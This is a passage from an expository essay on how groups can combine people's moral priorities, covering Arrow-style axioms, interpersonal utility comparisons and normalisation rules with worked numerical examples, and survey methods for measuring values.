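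Adler keeps weak Pareto and independence and adds three axioms. Anonymity means that swapping two advisors' rankings doesn't change the moral ranking. Intermediate Pareto means that if every advisor ranks one item at least as high as another, so does the moral ranking. Across-situation ranking consistency means that if the advisors rank two sets of items in the same pattern, the moral rankings of the two sets must also match.

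He defends anonymity and the Pareto axioms by saying that the advisors' preferences constitute the moral facts, so the advisors cannot all be mistaken and none of them is a special expert. A city that consults its residents can't use this defence, because residents may be misinformed or partial. It would have to appeal to something like political equality.

If the advisors could disagree in any way about three or more items, only the unanimity rule satisfies these axioms. Under this rule, one item is at least as good as another if and only if every advisor ranks it at least as high. For the five people, it ranks equality above security but does not rank liberty against either. For Ana, Ben and Carla, it does not rank any of the items.

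A simplified version of the argument shows why four advisors cannot outvote a fifth. Suppose they could. By anonymity, any four could then outvote the fifth, and by the reasoning in Arrow's proof, they could do so on any pair of values. Let advisors 1 to 4 rank liberty above equality, and advisors 2 to 5 rank equality above security. The group must then rank liberty above equality and equality above security, and therefore liberty above security, even if advisors 1 and 5 both rank security above liberty. So three advisors can outvote two. The same step shows that two can outvote three, and then that one can outvote four. But if any single advisor can outvote the rest, two who disagree must both get their way, which is impossible.

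The rule also can't produce a tie when advisors disagree. Suppose some advisors rank liberty first, then security, then equality, and the rest rank equality first, then liberty, then security. The advisors split the same way over liberty and equality as over security and equality. Adler's axioms require the same verdict for both pairs, so if liberty ties with equality, security does too. Liberty would then tie with security, although every advisor ranks liberty higher. To avoid this contradiction, the rule has to leave a gap between liberty and equality.

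The rule also leaves two values unranked if any advisor cannot compare them. In a large city, one resident's dissent or indecision would be enough to leave liberty and equality unranked. Adler acknowledges that the rule may leave too many gaps in the ranking, and considers several ways to avoid this.

One response is to deny that the advisors would disagree. The philosopher Michael Smith argues that fully rational people converge, because a rational justification for a desire must be one that other people could also see as a justification. If so, the moral ranking is the one they share. Adler replies that the concept of rationality does not clearly require this. Someone could impartially favour a more equal society, even if it had less total well-being, because equality fits the values she grew up with, and another person could reject that reason without making a logical error. In any case,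 actual residents do not converge.

Another way is to restrict the range of disagreement. Adler expects no advisor to prefer more torture when options differ only in how many babies someone tortures, but any ranking seems possible when the choice is between physical injury, loss of liberty and pain. If the possible rankings all fit on a line such as Black's, and the number of advisors is odd, majority voting satisfies all the axioms except consistency across situations. Adding that axiom brings back the unanimity rule if even one set of three items allows unlimited disagreement, because the rule applies to that set and consistency extends it to every other set of three.

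The argument therefore depends heavily on consistency across situations, which there are reasons to doubt outside Adler's setting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a related condition using two transfers of money from Peter to Paul. Peter is rich and Paul is poor in the first, and the reverse is true in the second. Paul wants the money and Peter wants to keep it in both cases, so the pattern of preferences is the same, but taking from the rich to give to the poor is morally different from doing the opposite. This problem doesn't arise for Adler's impartial advisors, who would presumably rank the two transfers differently, but it remains for real people who rank by self-interest.

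The remaining option is to drop independence, which allows the Borda count. Adler finds independence hard to give up. When a government compares a policy that increases happiness with one that increases liberty, it would be strange if which one is better depended on whether a third policy, on public health, was also under consideration. But he allows that someone might reasonably abandon independence after seeing that it leads to the unanimity rule. He is more doubtful about adding information on strength, because he does not think people ordinarily speak of degrees of moral satisfaction.

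### Preferences or judgements

Suppose four people rank liberty and equality as tied and a fifth ranks liberty higher. The unanimity rule ranks liberty higher, because nobody ranks it lower. Kemeny's rule chooses the ranking with the least total disagreement, and counts a tie against a strict ranking as half a disagreement. Ranking liberty higher gives a total of two disagreements and a tie gives only half of one, so Kemeny's rule chooses the tie.

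The better result depends on what the rankings express. Rabinowicz distinguishes preferring one thing from judging it to be better, and argues that minimising distance suits judgements but not preferences. If the five are stating preferences, the group can satisfy the fifth person without going against anyone else's preference. If they are judging how important the values are, the four who call them equal disagree with the fifth, and it is odd for one opinion to override four. The question "How important is liberty to you?" leaves it unclear whether a respondent is stating a preference or a judgement.

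The choice of distance also involves a judgement about compromise. For Ana, Ben and Carla, Kemeny's rule selects their own three rankings as joint winners, because each has 4 disagreements, while ranking all three values equally has 4.5. Rabinowicz considers the equal ranking the natural compromise. It is selected by a measure from Wade Cook and Lawrence Seiford, which adds up how far each value moves from its position on each person's list.

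### Whether the inner structure of values matters

Abia Alonso and colleagues say that ordinary preference aggregation "cannot be readily applied" to value systems, because values have inner structure and because social choice theory emphasises formal axioms, while combining value systems calls for ethical properties and criteria suited to the application. The contrast between formal axioms and ethical properties is weaker than it looks, since anonymity and non-dictatorship are ethical requirements about how much influence each person should have, and Arrow presented his conditions as value judgements. The method that Abia Alonso and colleagues discuss most also generalises Kemeny's rule, replacing the distance between rankings with a distance between value systems.

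Their point about structure depends on whether people share an interpretation. If they do, Arrow's theorem and the ordinary voting rules apply directly, but if they don't, a unanimous ranking may be worthless, as with the two citizens who both put security first but disagree about guns. Economists use the term "spurious unanimity" for cases where people share a preference for incompatible reasons, as when two men both want a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. Weak Pareto has little appeal in such cases.

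Combining the interpretations separately creates a further difficulty. Suppose one of three residents thinks that a budget promotes both liberty and security, another thinks it promotes only liberty, and the third thinks it promotes only security. Each claim has majority support, but only one resident accepts both. Rabinowicz describes this problem, the discursive dilemma, as a close relative of Condorcet's paradox.

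Structure also doesn't let a group avoid Arrow's theorem by ranking options instead of values. Each person's value system produces a ranking of the budgets, and a method for combining those rankings faces the same five conditions. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that the theorem does not apply to one person's deliberation, where values take the place of voters, because the way a moral value ranks options can't change. Her argument doesn't help a group, because people can change how they rank options.

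Restrictions on how people evaluate options can, however, limit how they disagree about them. Suppose an odd number of residents care only about liberty and equality, share an interpretation, so that they give each budget the same ratings on both values, and score budgets by adding up the weighted ratings. As the weight on liberty rises, a resident's preference between two budgets with different ratings switches at most once. The resident with the median weight is therefore never on the losing side of a majority vote, and majorities cannot cycle.

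With three values this protection disappears:

| Budget | Liberty | Equality | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Suppose three residents each give a weight of 0.8 to a different value and 0.1 to each of the other two. The resident who favours liberty scores the budgets 0.85, 0.50 and 0.15, so she ranks them A, B, C. The one who favours equality ranks them B, C, A, and the one who favours security ranks them C, A, B. Although the residents agree on every rating in the table, majority voting produces a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

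## Formal theory: comparing how strongly people hold their priorities

To consider how strongly its members hold their priorities, and not just how they rank them, a group needs numbers that mean the same thing for every member. In the 1940s, researchers worked out how to get numbers for one person's priorities. Researchers still disagree about how to compare these numbers between people, or whether it is possible at all.

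### Numbers without a common unit

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern measured strength of preference using gambles. Suppose Ana ranks four policies, with A first, B second, and C and D tied for last. We give A a score of 1, and C and D a score of 0. To score B, we ask her what chance of getting A, with C as the alternative, would be as good as getting B for certain. If she answers 5 per cent, B gets 0.05. As long as her choices between gambles are consistent in certain ways, she will always prefer the gamble with the higher average score, weighted by probability. Economists call a set of scores like this a utility function.

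The scores show that moving from B to A matters 19 times as much to Ana as moving from C to B. But our choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. Scores of 100, 5, 0 and 0 would predict the same choices, and so would any others we get by multiplying the originals by a positive number and adding a constant.

This causes no problem until we add a second person's scores. Ben scores the four policies 0, 1, 1 and 0. If we add his scores to Ana's original ones, B beats A by 1.05 to 1. If we use Ana's scores out of 100 instead, A beats B by 100 to 6. For the same reason, utility functions alone give no meaning to the claim that Alice's preference for coffee over tea is twice as strong as Bob's for beer over vodka, as MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020) point out in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. Observing more choices would not help, because everything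 Ana does is compatible with either set of scores.

### Levels and differences

Not every rule for combining scores needs the same comparisons. *Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* distinguishes comparisons of levels, such as "Ana is as well off under this budget as Ben is", from comparisons of differences, such as "Ana would gain as much from the change as Ben would lose". Here is a choice between two budgets:

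| | Ana | Ben | Sum | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget X | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Budget Y | 9 | 4 | 13 | 4 |

Adding up the scores favours X, while maximin, which judges each budget by its lowest score, favours Y. If we add 20 to both of Ben's scores, the gap between them stays the same, so the sum still favours X, by 36 to 33. But Ana now has the lowest score under both budgets, and maximin switches to X. If we instead replace all four original scores with their square roots, their order stays the same, so maximin still favours Y. But the gaps change, and the sum switches to Y, by 5 to 4. Maximin therefore requires score levels to be comparable between people, and the sum requires differences in scores to be comparable.

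In the 1970s Amartya Sen and others used this observation to classify rules for combining scores. They asked which changes to the scores make no real difference, and then which rules give the same result despite any such change.

| What we can compare between people | Changes that make no real difference | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Neither levels nor differences | A separate multiplier and a separate constant for each person | None that meets Arrow's other conditions |
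| Levels | Any transformation that preserves order, the same for everyone | Maximin, among others |
| Differences | One multiplier for everyone, but a separate constant for each person | The sum, among others |
| Both | One multiplier and one constant for everyone | The sum, maximin and mixtures of the two, among others |

The first row allows each person a full set of cardinal scores, but Sen proved that Arrow's theorem still applies unless those scores can be compared between people. In the third row, the sum is the only rule left if the group also requires independence, treats everyone alike and never goes against a preference that some members hold and none opposes.

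Comparing levels makes most sense for well-being, where it may be right to help the worst-off person first. It is harder to defend for moral priorities. If a low score means that a policy offends someone's values, maximin gives priority to whoever is most offended, who would often be a resident with extreme views. Groups that add up weighted scores need to compare only differences, but they still need a common unit.

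### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up in 1955. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states it with three conditions. Each person's ranking of gambles must satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, which are the consistency conditions that Ana had to meet. The group's ranking must satisfy them too. And if everyone finds one gamble at least as good as another, the group must agree, and must rank it strictly higher if at least one person does. It then follows that we can represent the group's ranking by a weighted sum of individual utilities:

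W(a) = Σᵢ λᵢ · Uᵢ(a)

Here Uᵢ(a) is person i's utility for option a, and λᵢ is a positive weight given to person i, distinct from the weights that person gives to values.

The weighted sum follows mainly from the third condition, that the group must be indifferent between two gambles if everyone in it is. The group's score for a gamble can therefore depend only on the individual scores. All of these scores, including the group's, are averages over the possible outcomes, so if we mix two gambles half and half, each score for the mixture lies halfway between the corresponding scores for the two gambles. Apart from a constant, which doesn't affect the ranking, only a weighted sum of the individual scores behaves this way for every possible mixture.

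The theorem does not determine the weights. Suppose we give Ben a weight of 1 and Ana a weight of λ. Policy A then scores λ and policy B scores 0.05λ + 1, so the group should choose A if λ is above about 1.053 and B if it is below. All three conditions hold in both cases. Studying Ana more closely would not reveal the right λ, because we could just as well express her scores out of 100, which would divide λ by 100.

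Sen and the economist John Weymark made a different criticism. They accepted, for the sake of argument, that the overall good is a sum of the utilities inferred from people's choices between gambles, but denied that these utilities measure well-being. A person might turn down a gamble because she dislikes risk rather than because the prize would do her little good. Greaves calls the dispute a "semantic storm in a teacup", replying that words like "well-being" did not refer to one precise quantity before decision theory, so Harsanyi was entitled to make them precise in his own way. For anyone measuring moral priorities, however, gambles and direct questions about importance could give different numbers for the same person, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer the gambles.

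The second condition has critics too. The economist Peter Diamond objected that when two people have equal claims to something only one can have, tossing a coin seems better than simply giving it to one of them. A weighted sum can never rank the coin toss above both outright gifts.

### Range and variance

Since neither choices nor Harsanyi's theorem provides a common unit, many researchers set one by rule. Range normalisation rescales each person's scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Variance normalisation divides each person's scores by the standard deviation of those scores, which measures how widely they spread around their average.

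Ana's scores average 0.2625 and have a standard deviation of about 0.426. Ben's average 0.5 and have a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Policy | Ana | Ben | Sum after range normalisation | Sum after dividing by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.35 |
| B | 0.05 | 1 | 1.05 | 2.12 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Range normalisation picks B and variance normalisation picks A. Ana cares about little except getting A, so most of her scores are close together and their standard deviation is smaller than that of Ben's scores. Dividing by this smaller number gives her scores more influence than his.

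Other rules are possible. Sen mentioned one that sets the worst option at 0 and makes all of a person's scores add up to 1, to show that range normalisation was not the only rule that might look fair. Each rule amounts to choosing a value of λ, the weight on Ana relative to Ben:

| What the rule makes equal for everyone | Weight on Ana relative to Ben | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score minus average score | 0.68 | B |
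| Range | 1.00 | B |
| Standard deviation | 1.17 | A |
| Average gap between two policies | 1.31 | A |
| Average distance from the median score | 1.90 | A |
| Average score minus lowest score (Sen's example) | 1.90 | A |

### The argument for an equal say

MacAskill and colleagues think there is a principled way to choose from this list. They mostly discuss a parallel problem, in which a person is unsure which moral theory is true. To weigh the theories' implications, she has to compare how much is at stake according to each, and the theories have no common unit either. Her credence in a theory (her degree of confidence in it) takes the place of the number of people who hold a view. Their principle is that theories in which she has equal credence should have an equal say in her decisions.

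The rules in the first and last rows of the table are ruled out because they measure from the average to just one end of the scale, so they treat a set of scores differently from its mirror image. For example, if nearly every option in one set is good and a few are terrible, then in its mirror image nearly every option is bad and a few are excellent. Nobody has given a reason why one of these sets should count for more than the other.

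Range normalisation passes that test but fails in another case. Sophie is 99 per cent confident in a version of utilitarianism in which the best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. She has 1 per cent credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying. Range normalisation makes the lie as serious for the absolutist theory as the gap between the best and worst outcomes is for the utilitarian one, so Sophie must tell the truth. Similarly, in a council, a resident who sorts all policies into acceptable and unacceptable could use her full range in almost every decision, while a resident whose scale has a catastrophe at the bottom would barely influence decisions about parking.

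One of the two formal arguments for variance uses geometry. We can plot a person's scores for two policies as a point, with one policy on each axis. A person whose point lies on the diagonal scores the policies equally and has no influence on the choice, and influence grows with distance from the diagonal. To give everyone an equal say, we rescale their scores until all the points are the same distance from the diagonal. This works for any number of policies, and the distance is always proportional to the standard deviation. But the argument relies on measuring distance in a straight line. If we add up the distances along each axis instead, the same argument supports the average distance from the median, and if we count only the largest of them, it supports the range. MacAskill and colleagues concede that straight-line distance is not obviously the right measure.

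The other argument comes from the theory of voting power. Suppose we know nothing about how the rest of the group will score the policies, and we give Ana slightly more weight. The chance that this changes the group's choice between two policies is proportional to the gap between them in her scores. If the choice does change, her gain equals that gap, so her expected gain is proportional to the gap squared. If we add up the squared gaps for all pairs of policies, we get a multiple of the variance of her scores. If we counted only the chance of changing the choice, we would get a multiple of the average gap instead.

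Two independent arguments lead to the same rule, which is some evidence in its favour, though each depends on a choice that someone could reasonably make differently. Both also take equal influence as the goal. If Ben really cares far more than Ana about everything on the list, variance normalisation removes that difference. MacAskill and colleagues distinguish three purposes that normalisation could serve: describing how strengths really compare, limiting the influence of people with extremely strong preferences, and reaching a fair agreement when there is no fact about how strengths compare. The case for an equal say is much stronger for the last two purposes than for the first.

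### Rescaling for every decision

A group also has to decide which options to normalise over. Using only the options currently on the table seems natural, but it can produce cycles. Here are the scores of ten residents for three policies, adapted from an example by MacAskill and colleagues:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four residents | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Three residents | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Three residents | 1 | 2 | 0 |

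With only two options, every rule in the earlier list gives each resident the same gap between their preferred option and the other, so normalising is equivalent to majority voting. The group chooses B over A by 7 to 3, C over B by 7 to 3, and A over C by 6 to 4. If the group instead normalises once, over all three policies, the scores stay in proportion to those in the table. C comes first with 11, followed by B with 10 and A with 9, and this order stays the same whichever two policies the group is choosing between.

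Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, found a second problem with rescaling every time. In his example, a person is about to learn something that will make one of two moral theories slightly more credible. A version with two people is simpler. Ana and Ben face two decisions. Ana has slightly more weight in the first, perhaps because it concerns her neighbourhood, and Ben has slightly more in the second.

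| | First decision | Second decision |
|---|---|---|
| Bold option | Ana 5, Ben 1 | Ana 1, Ben 5 |
| Cautious option | Ana 4, Ben 4 | Ana 4, Ben 4 |

In the first decision, Ana has one point at stake and Ben has three, but rescaling makes their stakes equal. Ana's extra weight then leads the group to pick the bold option. In the second decision, the same happens in Ben's favour. Each ends up with 5 + 1 = 6 points, when they could have had 4 + 4 = 8. Both are worse off on their own scales, so we can call the result worse without comparing Ana's points with Ben's.

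Normalising once over both decisions solves the problem here, because it preserves the difference between one point and three. Gustafsson objects that the right choice now would then depend on options that are no longer available. MacAskill and colleagues propose normalising over all the options a person might ever face, weighted by how likely she considered each one before she had any evidence. Gustafsson finds it implausible that her duty today should depend on what she thought then. This objection has less force for a council, because public bodies often bind themselves to rules they agreed on earlier. Residents could accept a fixed reference list of policies in the same way.

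The reference list would still affect the results. Gustafsson points out that adding a duplicate of an option can change the variance. In the example with four policies, suppose someone proposes a fifth that Ana and Ben each score the same as A. Ana's standard deviation rises to 0.482 and Ben's falls to 0.490. The weight on Ana drops from 1.17 to 1.02, and A, her favourite, now loses to B. Duplicates do not affect range normalisation, but new extremes do. If Ana instead scores the fifth policy 0 and Ben scores it −1, Ben's range doubles, his other preferences count half as much as before, and A beats B by 1.5 to 1.05.

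### Hausman's objection

Daniel Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, examined the theory that a person's well-being consists in how far her preferences are satisfied. He argued that anyone who takes the theory literally has to compare people by range normalisation, which he called the zero-one rule. If two people are both at the very bottom of their rankings, neither has any preferences satisfied, so neither can be worse off than the other. The same reasoning applies at the top. His range covers everything a person has conceived of, not just the available options.

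Hausman thought that the zero-one rule's results conflict with how we ordinarily judge who is better off. The rule implies that people who are good at imagining bliss are worse off than others in the same circumstances, because their actual lives fall further short of the top of their scale. He concluded that well-being is not the satisfaction of preferences. Weintraub, in a reply also titled *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, contends that Hausman's arguments for the rule fail. She adds that if a theory must permit ethically acceptable comparisons to be tenable, other plausible theories of the good face the same objection.

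MacAskill and colleagues offer their own rules as proof that the zero-one rule is not the only possibility. This does not quite answer Hausman, who was asking what it means for one person's preferences to be better satisfied than another's, not how to share out influence. His argument is a serious problem for anyone who presents normalised scores as measurements of well-being. It is not a problem for a city that normalises scores to give every resident an equal say, because the city is not claiming to measure well-being.

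### Weights that sum to 1

The convention that each person's weights on values sum to 1 is a normalisation like the others. Suppose one resident rates the importance of liberty, equality and security at 10, 6 and 4, and another rates them at 1, 0.6 and 0.4. Dividing by the totals gives both residents weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first may care passionately about all three values and the second hardly at all, but their records are now identical and count the same in any sum.

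It still makes sense to normalise, because the two residents may use the numbers differently and because anybody could otherwise gain influence by writing down bigger ones. Survey researchers make a related choice when they subtract each person's average answer from that person's scores.

Whether this convention matches range normalisation depends on the options. Suppose ratings on each value run from 0 to 1, and the options include one that a person rates 1 on every value and one that she rates 0 on every value. If her weights sum to 1, her total scores for these two options are 1 and 0, so her scores already have a range of 1. If this is true of everyone, the two normalisations coincide, as they do whenever everyone's total scores have the same range.

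Real lists of policies rarely include one that is best in every respect. Suppose the only choice is between policy X, which everyone rates 1 for liberty and 0 for equality, and policy Y, which everyone rates 0 for liberty and 1 for equality. Two residents give liberty a weight of 0.55 and equality 0.45. A third gives liberty 0.1 and equality 0.9. Y wins by 1.8 to 1.2 when the weighted scores are added up. Range normalisation stretches each person's gap between the two policies to the same size, which turns the decision into a vote that X wins by 2 to 1. So weights that sum to 1 do not give people an equal say in a decision, because people with lopsided priorities have more influence over a choice between their values than people with balanced ones.

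Variance normalisation gives everyone an equal say by making the standard deviation of each person's total scores the same. If everyone shares an interpretation, and the ratings on different values are equally spread out and uncorrelated across the options, that standard deviation is proportional to the square root of the sum of the person's squared weights. Researchers would therefore make each person's squared weights sum to 1. Compared with the usual convention, this would increase the influence of someone who weights three values equally by about 73 per cent relative to someone who cares about only one.

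### Imagining being someone else

Another approach compares people using what philosophers call extended preferences, which are preferences about being one person or another. For example, a resident can ask herself whether she would rather be Ana, with Ana's outlook and circumstances, under one policy, or Ben under another. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, explain that a single extended ranking covers what is better or worse for both Ana and Ben, whereas each person's ordinary preferences cover only what is better or worse for that person. If the extended ranking also includes gambles, such as an even chance of being either of them, it can be used to compare how much each would gain or lose from a change, as well as which of them is better off.

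Harsanyi believed that everyone would have the same extended preferences, in which case everyone would make the same comparisons. But one person might rather be a poor scholar than a rich banker, and another might prefer the reverse, without either being irrational. Their extended rankings then have to be combined into one, which raises the same difficulties as in the previous section. A ranking that records only what everyone agrees on leaves a huge number of lives unranked, while a version of Arrow's theorem applies to one that has to do more. Greaves and Lederman recommend giving up independence of irrelevant alternatives, although they believe that other problems are fatal to the whole approach.

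Hausman raises one such problem. Someone who would rather be Ira than Jill because Ira is better off has already made the comparison, so her preference cannot be what makes it true. If she would rather be one of them for some other reason, such as admiring Jill's nobility, her preference does not show who is better off. The approach is especially awkward for moral priorities. A person who prizes liberty would probably rather live as a free person with little security than as a secure person with little freedom. Researchers using such judgements to compare how strongly people hold their values would first have to combine judgements that already depend on those values.

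### Looking for a shared unit

A unit might also come from outside people's preferences. The nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth suggested using the smallest difference a person can notice as the unit. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Weighted Utilitarianism*, argue that this would, at least in principle, allow scientific comparisons between people. If people fail to notice very small differences, their utility functions are almost unique. Argenziano and Gilboa do not claim that societies should use such a unit. It would give more influence to people who make finer distinctions, and it is hard to see why they should deserve it.

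Caradonna and Raines (2026) develop a more general theory in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*. They start with a case where t extra units of one good raise each person's utility by exactly t, whatever else they have. A utility difference of 3 is then worth three units of that good to everyone. They extend the idea to any change in the state of society that comes in amounts we can add together, even if nobody could buy or sell it. They call a set of utility functions comparable if some change of this kind raises everyone's utility by the same number. They prove that a planner who uses only these comparisons, and otherwise accepts conditions like Arrow's, must rank options by the sum of people's utilities.

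Under their definition, there is no common unit if people's interests conflict so much that, in some situation, no change would please everyone. Money can also fail to provide one. In their example with three households, adding up a standard monetary measure of each household's utility favours one of two tax reforms, while adding up comparable utilities favours the other.

But there are often too many possible units. For example, if the group can choose lotteries over the four policies, Ana and Ben would both welcome moving some probability from D to B. Moving all of it is worth 0.05 to Ana and 1 to Ben. Dividing their scores by these numbers gives Ana 20, 1, 0 and 0 and leaves Ben's scores unchanged, so A beats B by 20 to 2. Both would also welcome moving probability from D to an even mixture of A and B. Moving all of it is worth 0.525 to Ana and 0.5 to Ben, and with this change as the unit,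 B beats A by about 2.10 to 1.90. Both units are valid by Caradonna and Raines's definition. The winner changes because a person's other preferences are worth more units when she cares less about the change used as the unit.

Caradonna and Raines use this to explain why Harsanyi's weights remain undetermined, since each set of weights corresponds to a different unit. Range normalisation also fits their scheme. When everyone agrees on the best and worst prizes, as with sums of money, the unit is a shift of probability from the worst to the best. Residents with different moral priorities usually do not agree on what is best and worst. A planner can use the theory to tell when adding up is coherent, but still needs an ethical reason for choosing one unit over another.

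### Comparisons drawn from concern for others

Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, takes the weights on people from the people themselves. Anyone who donates to one charity and not another, or supports a policy that helps some at the expense of others, has implicitly compared what is at stake for different people. Mori assumes that everyone cares at least a little about everyone else, and that they accept each person's own view of what is good for that person. Society then weighs people by the geometric mean of the weights that everyone gives them. For three people, this means multiplying the three weights together and taking the cube root. One of his examples, with names added, looks like this:

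| | Weight on Ana | Weight on Ben | Weight on Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's view | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben's view | 1 | 1 | 1/8 |
| Carla's view | 1 | 1/8 | 1 |
| Society | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The method's result does not depend on the units. If we double all the utility numbers for Carla's own life, everyone's weight on her halves, and so does society's. An ordinary average of people's exchange rates would be inconsistent. If one person counts Ben's gains twice as much as Carla's, and another does the opposite, the average rate is 1.25 whichever way round we calculate it, so Ben and Carla would each count for more than the other. The geometric mean of 2 and 1/2 is 1, so they count equally. Mori proves that, with at least three people, the method is the only one that satisfies three conditions. It must follow people's preferences when they are all exactly the same, ignore who holds which view,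 and, in decisions that affect only some people, ignore attitudes towards everyone else.

The method can still reject a proposal that everybody supports. Suppose a policy leaves Ana 8.5 worse off and Ben and Carla each 8 better off. By the weights in the table, Ana favours it by 7.5, and Ben and Carla by 0.5 each. Society's score is −8.5 + 4 + 4 = −0.5, so the policy is rejected. The method respects a principle that Mori calls individual sovereignty, which says that when a choice affects only one person, society should follow that person's preference. He proves that under this principle, concern for others can affect only the weights. He adds that anyone who wants such concern to count for more can treat this result as an argument that the principle is too strong. Some economists prefer to leave concern for others out, arguing that people with many well-wishers would otherwise count more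 than once.

Society also inherits any prejudice its members have. In the table, Ben and Carla each end up with half of Ana's weight because they care so little about each other. People could lose influence because of their race or class, or because they have few friends. Mori calls this a serious concern and notes that range normalisation has the same problem when people's utilities include their attitudes to others. He suggests that if his method describes how legislatures already work, the danger of prejudice helps to justify courts and constitutions that do not simply follow preferences.

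Mori's formula has a more basic difficulty with moral values, because it adds up how well each person's own life goes by that person's standards. A resident who ranks equality first usually wants it for everybody, including people she will never meet, so most of her commitment counts as concern for others. Under Mori's method, that concern could affect how much weight society gives to each person, but achieving equality would not count as a gain for her.

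## Survey studies: measuring priorities by ranking, rating and forced choice

The theories described so far start from rankings or numbers that people have supplied. Researchers collect these with questionnaires, and the form of the question affects the answers. When asked to rate their values, many people call every one very important, but ranking requires them to put one last.

### Four kinds of question

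*Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey* (Smallenbroek, Leijen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the main questionnaires developed. The social psychologist Milton Rokeach's Value Survey has one list of 18 end states, such as freedom, equality and a world at peace, and another of 18 ways of behaving, such as being honest or obedient. People rank each list from 1 to 18, which gives an order for all 153 pairs of values on that list. They don't compare values across the lists, so a researcher cannot tell whether a person puts equality above honesty. Critics also object that some entries, such as happiness, are feelings rather than goals.

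Schwartz adopted Rokeach's items, added new ones and replaced ranking with rating. In the 57-item version of his survey, people rate each item as a guiding principle in their lives from 0 (not important) to 7 (of extreme importance), with −1 for anything opposed to their values. Each item comes with a short explanation, such as "freedom of action and thought" for freedom. Researchers average the ratings of the items that belong to each of his ten basic values. In his Portrait Values Questionnaire, now the most widely used instrument, respondents read short descriptions of people instead of abstract words. They say on a six-point scale how much each person, such as a man who wants to be rich and own expensive things, is like them. The European Social Survey uses a version with 21 portraits.

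Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. Liberty and equality are not separate values among the ten. Freedom counts towards self-direction, along with creativity and independence, and equality counts towards universalism, along with tolerance and the protection of nature. Someone who loves nature and cares little about equality could therefore get a fairly high score for universalism.

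A third method is paired comparison. Bilsky, Gollan and colleagues (2015), in *On the relative importance of personal values*, showed people two of Schwartz's values at a time on a computer and asked how much more important one was than the other. Ten values make 45 pairs, which is manageable, but twenty would make 190.

Best-worst choice gets by with fewer answers. The refined version, which Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024) used in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, has 21 sets of five values. In each set, people pick the most important value and the least important one. Every value appears in five sets, and every pair of values meets in exactly one. The numbers fit because a set of five contains ten pairs, so 21 sets contain 210, which is also the number of pairs that 21 items can form. (Lake and colleagues score 20 values, one fewer than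 the design needs.)

Picking the most important of five values settles the order of four pairs, and picking the least important settles another three. A respondent who makes 42 choices therefore settles 147 of the 210 pairs. In the other 63, both values fell in the middle of their set, so researchers learn least about values that a person finds neither very important nor unimportant. Lake and colleagues score each value by dividing the number of times a person picked it as most important by the number of times she picked it as least important, then taking the square root. Scores run from 0.25 to 4. A value she never picked can get the same score as one she picked once as most important and once as least important.

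### Rankings against ratings

Merk, Schlotz and Falter (2017), in *The Motivational Value Systems Questionnaire (MVSQ)*, found that ranking took about as long as rating when people ranked only seven statements at a time. People spent about 13 seconds per statement, the same as for each item in Schwartz's survey, although the two surveys used different statements. In contrast, one estimate from 1979 was that ranking takes three times as long as rating.

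The best-known comparison of ranking and rating is Alwin and Krosnick's *The measurement of values in surveys*. In 1980 the General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults, randomly gave people different versions of a question about 13 qualities in a child, such as honesty, obedience and curiosity. *The Measurement of Values for Children*, an account of the experiment, covers the 973 parents who answered. Of these, 655 picked the three most desirable qualities and the most desirable of those, then the three least important and the least important of those. The other 318 rated every quality on a five-point scale.

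For the parents as a group, the two methods produced nearly the same order of values, with a correlation of 0.966. Honesty came first and acting as a child should came last in both. A researcher who only wanted to know what American parents valued most could have used either method.

Ranking and rating gave different results about which values go together. Parents who ranked good judgement and curiosity highly tended to rank obedience and good manners low, so their answers fitted a single scale running from self-direction to conformity. In the ratings, all 13 qualities were positively correlated. Self-direction and conformity formed two separate groups with a correlation of 0.68, so parents who rated one highly tended to rate the other highly too. Alwin and Krosnick suspected that some parents gave high ratings to everything, which would make any two qualities look compatible.

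Rankings are ipsative scores, which show a value's standing relative to the same person's other values. Each person's scores sum to a fixed total. The ranks of three values always sum to 6, for example, so moving one up means moving another down. According to Merk and colleagues, the average correlation between k ipsative scores is −1/(k − 1), which is −0.5 for three values and about −0.11 for ten. A survey in which people rank liberty, equality and security will therefore make the three look opposed, even if people who care about one usually care about the others. An ipsative test's covariances with any outside measure also sum to zero. If high scores for liberty and equality go with happiness, high scores for security must appear to go with unhappiness.

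Alwin and Krosnick also checked how well parents' occupation, education, income, race and religion predicted where the parents stood between self-direction and conformity. These predictors explained 44 per cent of the variation in the rankings and 27 per cent in the ratings, which is a point in favour of rankings. However, Alwin and Krosnick had chosen these predictors because they had worked in earlier studies, which also used rankings.

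Rankin and Grube compared ranking and rating in 1980 using Rokeach's values, and their results were more mixed. People who answered twice were slightly more consistent when ranking, but their ratings predicted other things about them somewhat better. Other researchers found that a person's order of values could differ noticeably between the two methods, mainly because raters can give several values the same score.

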